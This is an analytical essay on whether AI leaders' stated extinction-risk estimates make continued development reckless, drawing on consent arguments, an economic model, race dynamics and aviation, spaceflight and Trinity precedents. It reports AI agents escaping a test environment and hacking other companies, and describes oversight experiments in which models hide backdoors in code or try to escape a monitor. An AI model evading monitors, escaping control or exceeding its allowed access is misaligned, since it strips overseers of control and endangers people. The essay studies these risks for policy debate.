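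Being unsure about a risk doesn't make it smaller, so the argument still applies to a leader who pleads ignorance. If a revolver's six chambers are equally likely to hold no rounds or two, the chance of a shot is ½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓, which is again one in six. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance of 90% or more. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, "it'd be closed immediately" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Not knowing the risk is also a reason to investigate it before going ahead.

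In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and Russian roulette is a poor analogy in that respect. But developers who know how to reduce the risk have less excuse for going ahead without doing so. And when Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, he knew what his own company was doing about safety, so the figure presumably already allowed for a good deal of care.

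### Consent

Playing Russian roulette alone is foolish, but it wrongs nobody except perhaps the people who depend on the player. Someone who aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger seriously wrongs that person, even if the gun doesn't fire. By the same reasoning, a good outcome from AI wouldn't show that the gamble had been acceptable.

It makes little difference that the leaders would die too. A drunk driver endangers himself as well as pedestrians, and few people think this excuses him.

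The second premise is hard to dispute. Agreeing to a chatbot's terms of service is not consenting to a chance of extinction, and many of the people at risk have never used a chatbot. The third premise is plausible only because it is limited to large risks. If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could drive a car or fly an aircraft over a town. The threshold for a "large" risk is debatable, but Britain's nuclear inspectors put the unacceptable level for one member of the public at one in 10,000 a year, and one in six over a decade is about 180 times that annual rate.

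### The reply from benefits

The player could also offer the stranger a fortune. If the stranger knows the odds and takes the money, many people would still object, but the stranger has at least made a choice. If the player slips the money into the stranger's pocket and fires without asking, receiving the money doesn't count as consent.

But a benefit can sometimes justify imposing a deadly risk on someone without their consent. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a one in six chance of killing an unconscious patient if she will almost certainly die without it. Defenders of AI can argue that humanity is in a similar position, since everyone alive will die of something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he argues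 that not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk the benefits could justify in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for a while, then switch it off and keep the wealth. It should continue for as long as

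v < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With Jones's numbers, g/δ is 10. He starts v at about 6, based on American estimates of how much people will pay to avoid a risk of death. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

How fast v rises depends on a number economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal.

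| γ | Value of each doubling of income | Years of AI use | Final income | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | Half the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A society with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for enormous wealth, but one with a γ of 2 or 3 would stop taking that risk within five years.

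Jones's 1% is close to Hubinger's estimate of 1.05% a year. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, so society shouldn't start using AI in any row of the table. Amodei's 25% would be 2.8% a year if he meant the next decade, and AI would then have to raise growth above about 17% a year to be worth using.

Longer lives are a better reason to take the risk than greater wealth, because extra wealth adds less to people's happiness as they get richer, while an extra decade of healthy life is worth about as much as the one before. Jones found that the acceptable risk rises sharply when AI also reduces death rates, even for people who care little about more money.

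Even so, a large health benefit is a reason to build AI at some point, not necessarily now. About 60 million people die each year. If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is far more optimistic than Amodei's view, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. By this measure, reducing the risk from one in six to one in ten would justify a delay of almost nine years. The people who would die in those years have the strongest complaint against waiting.

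These calculations are no substitute for consent. Jones's model treats humanity as one person betting with their own life, but people have different values of γ. A company leader who would accept a 33% risk for great wealth is making that bet for people who wouldn't accept 2%. Half of the SARA respondents wouldn't accept even 1%, despite the large benefits offered.

### The reply from rivals

Company leaders more often argue that if they stopped, someone worse would carry on. Whitworth reports that one chief executive told Russell privately that he couldn't slow down because rivals would overtake his company. Amodei writes that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

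Suppose a careful player has a six-chamber revolver with one round in it and a careless player has one with two. If exactly one of them will fire at a stranger, the stranger is safer if the careful player does it, because the risk is 17% instead of 33%. But if the careless player will fire anyway, a shot from the careful player adds to the risk. The stranger then survives both shots with a probability of 5/6 × 4/6, or 56%, so the risk rises from 33% to 44%.

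Which case resembles AI depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first company to build superintelligence decided the outcome for everyone, its turn at the trigger would replace its rivals' turns. If any company's system could cause the disaster, each additional developer adds to the risk, like another loaded gun. A small-scale example of the second case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

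Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to make its rivals safer by example, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In the game, this amounts to persuading the careless player to remove some rounds. Since Amodei doesn't claim that Anthropic's turn replaces anyone else's, the careless player's risk would have to fall from 33% to 20% for the stranger to be no worse off. The stranger's chance of surviving both turns would then be 5/6 × 4/5, the same as the original 4/6.

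That could happen, but Anthropic's presence also has the opposite effect. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to join both races by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety. Recruits' stories are some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but they don't show which effect is larger.

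### The employees' letter and stopping alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and the total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

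The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. But they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Axios summarised the letter as an admission that no company can risk slowing down alone. The signatories wrote only that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". A Russian roulette player who keeps firing would be excused only by being unable to stop, not by being unwilling.

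Companies have briefly paused or delayed training on their own. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence against Russell's claim that investors would punish restraint, because the delay was short and other news may have moved the share price.

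These are small steps. Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares such steps to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. If six more generations of models led to superintelligence, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days.

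A longer stop by one company might well achieve little. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic said in June it would pause only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions".

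If leaders really believe they have a one in six chance of dying, they may be in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each player might race if the others race, but would rather everyone stopped than win alone. Players in such a game would stop without being forced if they had good evidence that the others would stop too. Axios instead calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do.

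The letter therefore weakens competition from rivals as a general excuse. A player who says "I'd put my gun down if they did" has a duty to help arrange that, and to accept when the others agree. The signatories took a step towards that. Amodei's position is less clear, because he supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition explains only why a pause is infeasible, so he has to rely on the benefits of AI to argue that it is undesirable.

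### Can governments consent for the public?

Governments routinely accept risks for their citizens. They license reactors and set speed limits without asking everyone who might die, and a rule that required unanimous agreement would let one objector veto any project. The reply to the Russian roulette argument is that if voters can authorise a government to run these risks, they can also authorise it to allow AI.

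This is the best answer to the second premise, but it works only if a government has made a decision. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord endorses outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but it leaves the companies to police themselves. A government that lets companies regulate themselves hasn't weighed a one in six risk and accepted it on the public's behalf. Russell's complaint is that governments have left this decision to the companies.

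A proper vote in Congress would be much closer to consent, but only for Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Governments can also face the same competitive pressure as companies. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the July letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Consent given under that pressure would count for less, as a signature given under threat does.

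### A leader who believes the odds

Suppose a player aims a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its six chambers holds a live round. The gun doesn't fire, and the round turns out to be a dummy. The stranger was never in danger, but the player still acted terribly, because he took what he believed was a one in six chance of killing someone.

The same applies to a leader who sincerely believes that AI has a one in six chance of killing everyone and builds it anyway, without a good enough justification. That person is acting recklessly even if AI turns out to be harmless. But in both cases, the recklessness doesn't show how great the danger is. A government deciding whether to halt AI development needs separate evidence about that danger.

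Awkwardly, the argument falls hardest on people who are candid. It doesn't apply to LeCun, who thinks the risk is tiny, provided that he has looked at the evidence with reasonable care. It does apply to a leader who believes the odds are high but never states a number, because it depends on what the leader believes. Deliberately avoiding an estimate, like refusing to check a revolver's cylinder for bullets, doesn't exempt a leader either.

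How a person acts on the belief also matters. Hubinger puts the risk above 10%, but he works on alignment, which is meant to reduce it. He can defend his job if he thinks his work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by helping Anthropic go faster. A chief executive who decides when to train the next model has a harder case to make.

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But a safe outcome is possible even in Russian roulette with five of six chambers loaded. To answer Russell, Amodei would have to say how high the risk could go before Anthropic stopped.

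## The argument that no other industry would be allowed to proceed

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it. They wrote in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that AI companies were in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". They added that drug companies can't sell a new medicine without rigorous safety checks, and that biotech labs can't release new viruses to impress their shareholders.

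The "half" comes from the 162 people who answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey's question about losing control of AI. Harari and colleagues gave the number as over 700, which is how many people answered any part of the survey. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, points out that the 162 were only 4% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. Most of the 162 presumably did not help build the leading companies' systems, so they were not much like the aeroplane's engineers. The Axios version, in which Boeing's head of safety gives the warning, is a closer analogy because Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic.

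The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that engineers estimate the chance of a crash from well-understood physics and a lot of data, whereas the AI figures are "just made-up numbers". He added that an airline gains nothing by telling passengers that flying is dangerous, but AI experts benefit when people believe their technology is extremely powerful, and could easily deceive themselves into believing it too.

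One can answer that ignorance makes boarding less reasonable. If the engineers said they didn't understand why the aircraft stayed up and that their 10% was a guess, few passengers would feel reassured. A regulator wouldn't either, since it doesn't certify an aircraft whose maker can't calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

This answer rebuts the claim that companies should carry on because the risk is unknown. It doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 10%. People can invent a frightening number about anything, so a regulator needs some reason to think the danger is real before counting a lack of data against the product. Giansiracusa replied "Amen to this!!" to the passage about medicines and viruses. He rejected the percentage but still wanted AI companies to move more slowly.

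### A factual premise and a principle

The aeroplane argument rests on the factual premise that no other industry accepts such odds or would be allowed to. Neil Thompson relied on this premise when he said that the risks in his survey would be "intolerable" in nuclear power and aviation. The argument also depends on the principle that governments should treat similar risks the same way. Someone who rejects that principle could agree that AI gets unusually lenient treatment and see nothing wrong with that.

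The principle concerns how a government treats one industry compared with another. It differs from the consent premise in the Russian roulette argument, which concerns what a company owes to the people it endangers. If all eight billion people agreed to run the risk from AI, nobody could complain about a lack of consent, but the inconsistency would remain, because governments don't let an airline sell tickets for an uncertified aircraft even to passengers who know the odds and want to go.

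A government that let every industry run a 10% risk of killing the public would be consistent, but it would still wrong its citizens. Consistency alone doesn't determine which industry's rules should change, because a government could achieve it either by making AI companies meet nuclear standards or by letting reactors operate at the risk that insiders attribute to AI. Most people who make the argument assume that the nuclear and aviation limits are roughly right.

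### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once let an aircraft model keep flying after calculating that it would crash repeatedly, even though aviation is the usual example of an industry that would never accept the odds of catastrophe that AI insiders estimate. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

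In December, FAA staff estimated what would happen if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed the software. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life, assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft, published the estimate. It thought the assumption about pilots was far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator and would have lost a real aircraft.

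The staff assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. At 10 to 15 flying hours a day, that rate is 20 to 30 times the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. If each aircraft made four flights a day, a passenger's risk of dying on any one flight would still have been only about one in 14 million.

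The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it did not intend to run this risk for 30 years. At the projected rate, about 350 aircraft flying for seven months would have had roughly a 2% chance of another fatal crash. By March 2019, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft since the first accident. That month, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

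Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to wait for new software. "Pilots are part of the system," he told the committee's staff. He said he wasn't familiar with the projection's details, and the committee never established which senior officials had known about it. Stephen Dickson, a later FAA administrator, testified that officials hadn't known the root cause of the first crash. The committee rejected this because the agency had already decided that MCAS needed a design change, according to Dickson's own written account.

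So a regulator can tolerate a risk well above its own limit for a while when the product is already in use. Grounding a fleet strands passengers and is very expensive for airlines, so officials look for reasons to avoid it. The FAA seems very unlikely to certify a new design whose maker projected 15 fatal crashes from a single fault. The case weakens the claim that regulators always enforce their limits, but each passenger's risk was more than a million times lower than one in ten.

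### The Space Shuttle and later crewed missions

Crewed spaceflight has carried risks close to those in the aeroplane story. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

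Earlier rocket flights provided evidence to decide between them. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. With mature rockets and special care over parts, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but probably not 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman, whose own estimate was "of the order of a percent", asked why, in that case, the managers' judgment differed so much from the engineers'.

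Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to work out the actual risk at each stage of the programme. The risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for some of the other early flights, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

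These figures could be slightly high. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights it made without a loss before the Challenger accident. NASA may have been lucky, or hindsight may have made the early flights look worse than they were. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The astronauts had volunteered, but the official figure gave them a false idea of the odds. Feynman thought astronauts, "like test pilots, should know their risks". He objected most to NASA encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the dead was a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, though Feynman suspected she understood the danger better than the managers' claims suggested.

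NASA now openly states much higher odds. For its first two Artemis Moon landings, which it hopes to launch in 2028, the threshold for losing the crew is 1 in 40 during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission (Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*). Apollo crews faced a 1 in 10 risk, according to the same article. NASA's requirement for commercial spacecraft is 1 in 270 for long stays at the International Space Station, where it has far more experience. NASA's inspector general found gaps in the lander tests and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident, and noted that NASA would have no way to rescue stranded astronauts (NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*).

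A threshold of 1 in 30 is a third of Hubinger's 10%, and the astronauts face it over a single mission instead of a decade. Taken literally, the factual premise is false, since the US government has knowingly approved a risk of this order. But it approved the risk for a few trained volunteers. US rules for commercial launches also treat volunteers and the public differently for the same launch. A space tourist may accept the danger after signing a statement that the government hasn't certified the craft as safe, but the risk of death or serious injury to each member of the public on the ground can't exceed one in a million per launch.

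### Early aviation, and how the cases differ

Early aviation went ahead with high risks, almost no regulation and no numerical limit on risk for new aircraft to meet. In 1908 Orville Wright crashed while demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. The United States didn't require federal licences for pilots and aircraft until Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

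| Case | Odds of death | Who bore the risk | Did they agree to it? | Did they know the odds? | How many could die at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX between the two crashes | About 1 in 14 million per flight, from the FAA's projection | Passengers, crew and a few people on the ground | They chose to fly, but not with this fault | No | About 200 |
| Early Shuttle flights | About 1 in 10 per flight | The crew | Yes | Only partly | 7 or 8 |
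| Artemis Moon landings | Up to 1 in 30 per mission | The crew | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Early aeroplanes | High, but nobody calculated it | Mostly pilots and their passengers | Mostly | Roughly | A handful |
| Advanced AI, on Hubinger's estimate | More than 1 in 10 in a decade | Everyone | No | Some insiders have given estimates, which others dispute | Everyone |

The activities with odds near one in ten endangered a few people who had agreed to take part. In the 737 MAX case, where the public was at risk, the odds for each person were tiny. This contrast makes AI look more exceptional, because its estimated odds of catastrophe are similar to those of an early Shuttle flight, and it puts more people at risk than any airline does.

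Four cases can't establish what every industry does, and some legal products are very dangerous. The World Health Organization estimates that cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them. Second-hand smoke also kills many people who never chose to smoke. Governments allowed the industry to grow before they knew this and have since found it hard to close. Tobacco is a good reason to doubt that governments treat similar risks alike, though few people would recommend it as a model for regulating AI.

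### The Trinity test

The closest precedent for a risk to everyone is the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. From 1942, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, had worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill nearly everything on Earth.

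Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, discussed this danger with the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later writers have misquoted the figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is ten times larger, and calls the story apocryphal.

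Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, denied that anyone had found a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. Bethe was right about the physics, since the laws of nature either allow the reaction to spread or don't. But before the test, a physicist could reasonably have used a small probability to express doubt about whether the calculation was correct.

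In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, contrasts this with a 1946 study that correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than the nitrogen in the air.

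Jason Matheny, then director of a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a less favourable version. He says that, by one account, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%, and nobody did the calculations that showed why it was impossible until after the test (CSET). The 1946 date of the study fits this version, but Compton described a calculation that came before the test. Even if Fermi said 10% at some point, that doesn't show that the people who approved the test believed it.

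In Compton's account, the project's leaders would accept a risk to everyone of at most about three in a million. Hubinger's 10% is about 33,000 times that. In Bethe's account, they went ahead because they considered the catastrophe impossible. Neither account is a precedent for knowingly accepting a one in ten chance of killing everyone, even though the government was at war and racing to build a weapon before Germany could. However, Trinity is weak evidence of what a regulator would allow, because the project was secret and no outside body could have stopped it.

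### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to do a calculation like Compton's before they build superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He and his co-authors named the probability that humans lose control of such a system the *Compton constant*, and Tegmark put it at 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated it and agreed, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

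Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, noted that most assurances about keeping control of advanced AI had been only qualitative, unlike the standards for reactors and aircraft. They tried to quantify one proposed method, in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger, untrusted one.

They pitted AI models against each other in four games, with one side in the role of supervisor and the other trying to defeat it:

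- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer hidden among them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite answers to a question and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and the other looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers then used a chess-style rating to estimate how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

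A large gap in ability might be easier to manage in several small steps. A trusted model would first check one slightly stronger than itself. If that model passed, it would help to check the next, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole chain has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance. Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail, and the team calculated the best number of steps for each game.

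With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, 90.0% and 90.6%, match Tegmark's figure.

The 90% figure can be read as the chance that superintelligence escapes human control only if the games resemble real supervision, a model told to play an escaping AI behaves like one actually trying to escape, and the stronger system is hostile. If only one in five such systems ever tried to escape, a 90% failure rate would mean an 18% chance of losing control. The calculation also leaves out other protections, such as cutting the system off from the internet or deciding not to build it.

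Other assumptions make the figure too low. A superintelligence might be far more than 400 points above the best trusted model, and the success rates fall as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if people must repeat the exercise for each new generation of AI. Even if supervision had a 10% chance of failing each time, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after seven generations.

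The team described its games as simple and wrote that success rates from more realistic tests could be used to estimate the Compton constant. So the 90% is best read as a warning that this kind of supervision often failed in simple tests, with models from early 2025 or before. Compton's colleagues could compare the energy that fusion releases with the energy that hot gas radiates. Nobody has an equation like that for a superintelligent system, though the games make the assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute.

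### Should governments treat AI like other industries?

Regulators treat similar risks differently even within one industry. The British and Dutch figures for chemical accidents differ 500-fold, so it is hard to object to AI's treatment merely because it is different. But Hubinger's estimate is far above even the looser British figure, so disagreement among regulators can't explain the gap. Defenders of the AI companies need to show that AI differs from the other industries in some way that matters.

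One possible difference is that AI is a young technology. New machines are usually dangerous at first and get safer as people learn from failures. Benjamin and colleagues found that for several families of rockets, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. The Wright brothers could not have flown if they had needed to meet the standards for a modern airliner.

This is a good reason to tolerate failures that people can survive and study, but not extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Hamlin found that NASA substantially reduced the Shuttle's risk only after events such as the Challenger and Columbia accidents showed where the danger lay. AI companies can learn from smaller accidents, such as OpenAI's breach in July 2026, but only if those accidents reveal the causes of a larger one.

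The record of young technologies also suggests that early risk calculations tend to be too low. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. For nuclear power, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By 2014 there had been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, and the first two came within the first 4,000. Nobody can apply the same correction to Hubinger's 10%, which didn't come from such a calculation and could be too high. But this history gives regulators a reason to want a wider margin for a new technology.

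The benefits of AI might also justify different treatment. An airline passenger gets a trip, whereas AI could help nearly everyone, including people with diseases that doctors can't yet cure. But reactors also benefit millions of people who live far from them, and the NRC still holds them to strict goals. AI does have one advantage in fairness, since everyone would share the risk and might share the gains, whereas a chemical plant's neighbours bear most of the danger while its customers may live in another country.

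Harari and colleagues dismiss the benefits of AI too quickly when they say that the height of the "skyscraper" doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. A large enough benefit can justify some risk of losing everything, as Charles Jones's calculations show. The acceptable risk depends on the size of the benefit and how people value it, and in other industries a public body makes that judgment. The benefits are therefore a better argument for setting a different limit for AI than for letting the companies choose it.

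Sundin objects that the dangerous machine doesn't exist yet, and that there isn't even a blueprint for it. He writes that asking AI researchers about the risk from superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, how dangerous a jumbo jet would be.

But regulators routinely assess things that don't exist yet. A British chemical company must submit a safety report before it builds a large new site. Sundin is right that such a company can at least describe its plant, while an AI company may not know what its next model will be able to do. That is a strong objection to banning today's chatbots because of Hubinger's 10%, which he never meant to apply to them. Regulators don't normally approve a design they can't assess, though, so this uncertainty is a poor reason to let companies build the next system without seeking approval.

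A harder problem is knowing when the danger would begin. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype over empty land with two test pilots aboard, and the public faces almost no risk until airlines start carrying passengers. But a sufficiently capable AI system might be dangerous while its developers were still training or testing it. If so, a certificate required only before release would come too late, and a regulator would have to intervene earlier, with less evidence.

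The claim that no other industry would be allowed to proceed is too broad. NASA accepts similar odds for volunteers, early aeroplanes flew before anyone regulated them, and the FAA let a faulty airliner stay in service. These cases don't contradict a narrower claim, that regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and large chemical sites would not approve a new project whose own safety experts gave it a one in ten chance of killing large numbers of the public, unless the company produced strong evidence that those experts were wrong. The company has to provide that evidence before it starts. A critic can ask for the same rule for AI without claiming that the true risk is 10%, or that AI must meet the airliner limit of one in a billion.

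## The reply that the percentages are not risk assessments

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

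Huang sells chips to the companies whose product Hinton is warning about, but Hinton largely agrees with him about where the number comes from. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling", according to Axios. In an earlier CBS interview, he also called his 10–20% a wild guess and said only that the chance of AI taking control was very likely between 1% and 99% (Nolan, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

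On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Hinton said that 10% was not unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to make the estimate (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026)). Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". He may have had a different event in mind. But if an engineer's estimate of the chance that a dam will burst fell tenfold in six weeks, the people living below it would want to know what new measurements justified the change.

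### How engineers calculate a risk

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates risk from parts that other people can check. In the example of the reactor with two backup generators, a flood that could stop both raised the yearly chance of losing all power to about one in 18,000. The same calculation shows how to lower that risk. Adding a third generator beside the other two would lower it only to about one in 20,000, because the flood would stop that one too. Moving one of the original two to ground the flood couldn't reach would lower it to about one in 180,000.

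A full assessment covers thousands of such sequences and adds up their probabilities. The total may still be wrong, but a critic can point to the mistake, for example by checking the generators' failure rate against the maintenance records or noticing that the analysts left out floods.

Hubinger gave no such breakdown for his 10%. Someone who thinks the figure is too high can't tell whether Hubinger overestimates the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, the chance that it turns against people, or the chance that people fail to stop it.

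### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The fullest argument against using these percentages is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They accept people making such forecasts but object to governments acting on them. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly would owe those companies an explanation, and an expert's estimate of 10% wouldn't be enough. People would likewise ask for evidence if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

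Forecasters usually get their evidence from similar past cases, known as a *reference class*. A car insurer, for example, can look up how often drivers of a certain age in a certain city have accidents. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

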